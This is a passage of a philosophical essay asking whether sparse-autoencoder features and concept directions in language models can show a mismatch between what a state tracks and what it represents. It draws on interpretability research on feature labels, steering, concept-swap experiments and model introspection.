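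Sometimes a label is inaccurate because of the feature itself. In absorption, a feature seems to track a concept but stays inactive in certain arbitrary cases, where a different feature activates instead. No short label can describe such a feature accurately. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish failures of the label from failures of the autoencoder, which include features that activate on passages with nothing coherent in common.

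Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and recommend treating a label as a hypothesis. On their scale, a few selected passages are weak evidence for a label, while strong evidence includes tests on near misses, passages that a wrong label would fail to exclude. They also cite work in which features from models with randomized weights scored, in several settings, about as well as features from trained models. A good score therefore doesn't show that the feature reflects something the model learned.

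### Changing a feature

A perfect description of what activates a feature may still reveal little about what the feature does. One feature that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied activates mainly on passages about competition in business and finance, but it makes words related to war more likely. For each of 100 features, the researchers compared two labels that had passed their tests, one based on the passages that activate the feature and one based on the words it promotes. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For 23 features the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for the other 23 the label based on promoted words was more general.

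Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features closely tied to particular input words rarely have a clear effect on the output. When they amplified a feature for "hair," the model continued "She saw" with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. A feature that activates on "primary" had no such effect, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school," as though the previous word had been "primary."

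Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, asked whether the correlation between a feature's activity and a model's output predicts how the output will change when the feature is changed. When they removed single features, predictions based on correlation got the direction of the effect right in 17 to 35 percent of cases. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the model's internal state, got it right in 91 to 97 percent.

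They also prove that correlations generally can't settle the matter. Suppose y, the second number in a state, is 0 in every natural passage. The formulas x and x + 5y then describe the output equally well. But if a researcher adds 1 to y, the first formula predicts no change in the output and the second predicts a change of 5.

Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that editing a feature may change the model's answer through a pathway that is usually inactive, so a successful edit doesn't by itself show what the feature normally does.

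### Running the mismatch argument on a feature

The first premise of the mismatch argument about the invented "heat" feature would be that, on a tracking theory, the feature represents what it tracks. The second would be that the feature represents something else, according to evidence that does not come from tracking.

The label "heat" can't support the second premise because it is a guess about what the feature tracks, made by a language model after reading passages that activate the feature. If the guess is wrong, the first premise needs a better description of the tracked property, but this is no objection to the tracking theory. In the tomato case, introspection and psychological role gave independent evidence for the second premise. The nearest equivalents in a model are its reports about its own states and the effects of a state on its output and inferences.

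A feature's effect on the next word is poor evidence of what the feature represents. The "primary" feature promotes "school" because "school" often follows "primary." Similarly, someone who thinks of salt may say "pepper" without having thought of pepper first. Effects on inference are better evidence, because they can show that the model uses a state as though it were about a particular thing.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested such effects in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the model's states that, on average over a thousand passages, makes the model more likely to say that word then or later. These directions differ from autoencoder features because the researchers define the directions by their effects, not by the passages that activate them.

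When the model is given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is," it answers 8, and the direction for "spider" is active even though the word never appears. When the researchers swapped the strength of that direction with the strength of the one for "ant," the answer became 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated step, the swap produced the expected answer in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another experiment, swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together.

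This is good evidence that the model uses one state as though it were about spiders. But the state also becomes active when a text describes a spider, so the model's use of the state matches what the state tracks, and a tracking theorist would have predicted the result.

However, a model can use different internal states to report a piece of information and to act on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French." When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The direction that guided its reports did not guide its writing, so evidence from reports may concern only a small part of what a model's states track.

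### What a model reports about itself

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic developed a direct test of models' reports about their internal states, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers add the state associated with a concept to the model's ordinary state and ask whether the model notices anything unusual. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one model given the state for text in capital letters reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept." Models gave sensible reports like this in only some trials, and according to the original paper, apparent introspection in language models is often an illusion.

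When Gurnee and colleagues used their own directions to add a concept, the model reported it in most trials. They also split the states for concepts into a part that these directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in a typical state. When a model thought of an item and then named it, swapping this part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

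Other results are weaker. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an open model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that anyone had added a concept. Adding one raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, though better prompting made this increase much larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. After extra training, one model's predictions of its own behavior suggested that it had access to internal information. But when other models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of different models.

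Even if the model's reports were accurate, they would not be enough to establish the second premise. Gurnee and colleagues obtained the state for a concept by asking the model to talk about that concept and recording its internal state just before it answered. If the model then reports the concept, its report agrees with what the state tracks. If it reports nothing, the natural conclusion is that it failed to detect the state, not that the state has a different content. A critic of tracking theories would need a model that consistently reported one thing when it was in a state that tracked another.

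The reports are also in English. If a model's word "lightning" gets its meaning from the people who wrote the training text, we may learn from the word what those people meant without learning what the model's state represents.

### Only the label is wrong

A tracking theorist can say that the invented feature represents whatever it tracks and that "heat" is a bad label. This is the most natural way to describe the cases in the table, since few people would conclude that the Dart feature represents web development and is nearly always in error.

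The theorist still has to say what the "heat" feature tracks. It might track temperature, in which case 400 of its activations are errors. It might instead track "temperature or spicy food or sporting contests," or, if the word appears in every passage, the word "heat." This is Fodor's disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends looking at the feature's function in the larger system. To do this, researchers could remove the feature while the model reads each kind of passage and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If they get worse only for passages about temperature, the other activations are probably errors. If they get worse for all three kinds, the feature's function covers all three.

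Absorption is harder for the tracking theorist to accommodate. On a tracking theory, a feature that responds to every mention of temperature except a few arbitrary ones would represent "temperature, except in these cases," which seems an odd thing to represent. The theorist can reply that such a feature is a product of the autoencoder's training and has no function in the model. That seems right, but it means tracking theories assign contents to a model's states and only indirectly to the units researchers label.

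### If content depends on role

If a feature's content depends instead on what the model does with it, a real mismatch is possible. The feature that responds to business competition but makes words about war more likely looks like an example, since it would reliably represent a price cut as an act of war.

The way people write explains this case better. They write about trade wars and bidding wars, so a model that predicts their words should predict "war" in such passages, whether or not it represents business as war. The 13 features whose two labels had no clear relation don't seem to be better cases for the mismatch argument. One of them responds to mentions of notable places, organizations and events and promotes words about self-reflection and purpose. It is hard to believe that this feature represents places as self-reflection, and without a plausible second content there is nothing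 to contrast with the tracked content.

Stronger evidence would come from the inferences the model draws when a state is active. A state might become active whenever a text describes a spider but lead the model to answer that the animal has six legs, lives in a colony and follows scent trails. A tracking theorist could say that the model has several false beliefs about spiders. But if the errors accumulated and all of them fit ants, it would become more plausible that the state represents ants.

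A theory of role also has to specify which effects matter. According to Woodward, Mendelovici holds that theories relying on functional role alone fail to predict that states have determinate contents, and that adding tracking relations to fix this brings back the mismatch problem. A feature's role may also depend on all the other features. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues that the discovery of separately interpretable features need not refute a holist view of meaning in large language models. If he is right, a short label for a single feature may leave out much of what gives the feature its content.

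### Representation without content

Mendelovici can accept all these results and still deny that the features have any intentional content. She allows that causal relations can ground a kind of representation, which Woodward says she calls "TR-representation," but she doesn't count it as intentionality. If language models are not conscious, their features have only this kind of representation, as the toad's prey detectors may. The second premise then fails because the features have no other content for the evidence to reveal, so there is no mismatch.

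This verdict is consistent with her treatment of unconscious states in people, so she didn't invent it for models. It is hardest to accept in the spider experiment. The model infers an animal from a description, draws a conclusion about its legs, and changes the conclusion when researchers change the inferred animal. Yet on her view, none of this is about spiders in the way a person's thought is.

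The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the phenomenal intentionality theory covers only actual intentional states, so its defenders can allow that merely possible ones have nothing to do with consciousness. Language models are actual, so a model with original intentionality and no consciousness would be a counterexample to the theory. But Mendelovici defines intentionality by examples from our own experience, and people disagree about whether the model's state is another example of it. She also can't use a mismatch inside an unconscious model against tracking theories, because on her view such a model could not contain one.

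### If models were conscious

On Mendelovici's theory, if a model were conscious, what it was like for the model to be in a state would determine what the state represented, and this might differ from what the state tracked. A text-only model's state for "red," which tracks patterns in how people write, might have a reddish character or one that no human has ever experienced. The label would not be evidence for either possibility. The model's reports would be better evidence, but only if its experience helped cause them, since a model trained on human descriptions of red could produce the same words without having the experience.

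Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience. They compare their reportable directions with the global workspace, a theory on which information becomes consciously accessible when many brain processes can read it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the comparison. If these directions do form such a workspace, and only what is in it is conscious, Mendelovici's theory would assign contents to the small reportable part of a model's states. Most features lie outside that part and would still have only tracking representation.

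Tye and Dretske would not need to change their verdict, because they hold that the character of an experience is itself a tracked content. On their view, a conscious model would experience whatever its states track. For a text-only model, that might be patterns in text rather than colors. To claim a mismatch, a critic would first have to find out what the model's experience of "red" was like.
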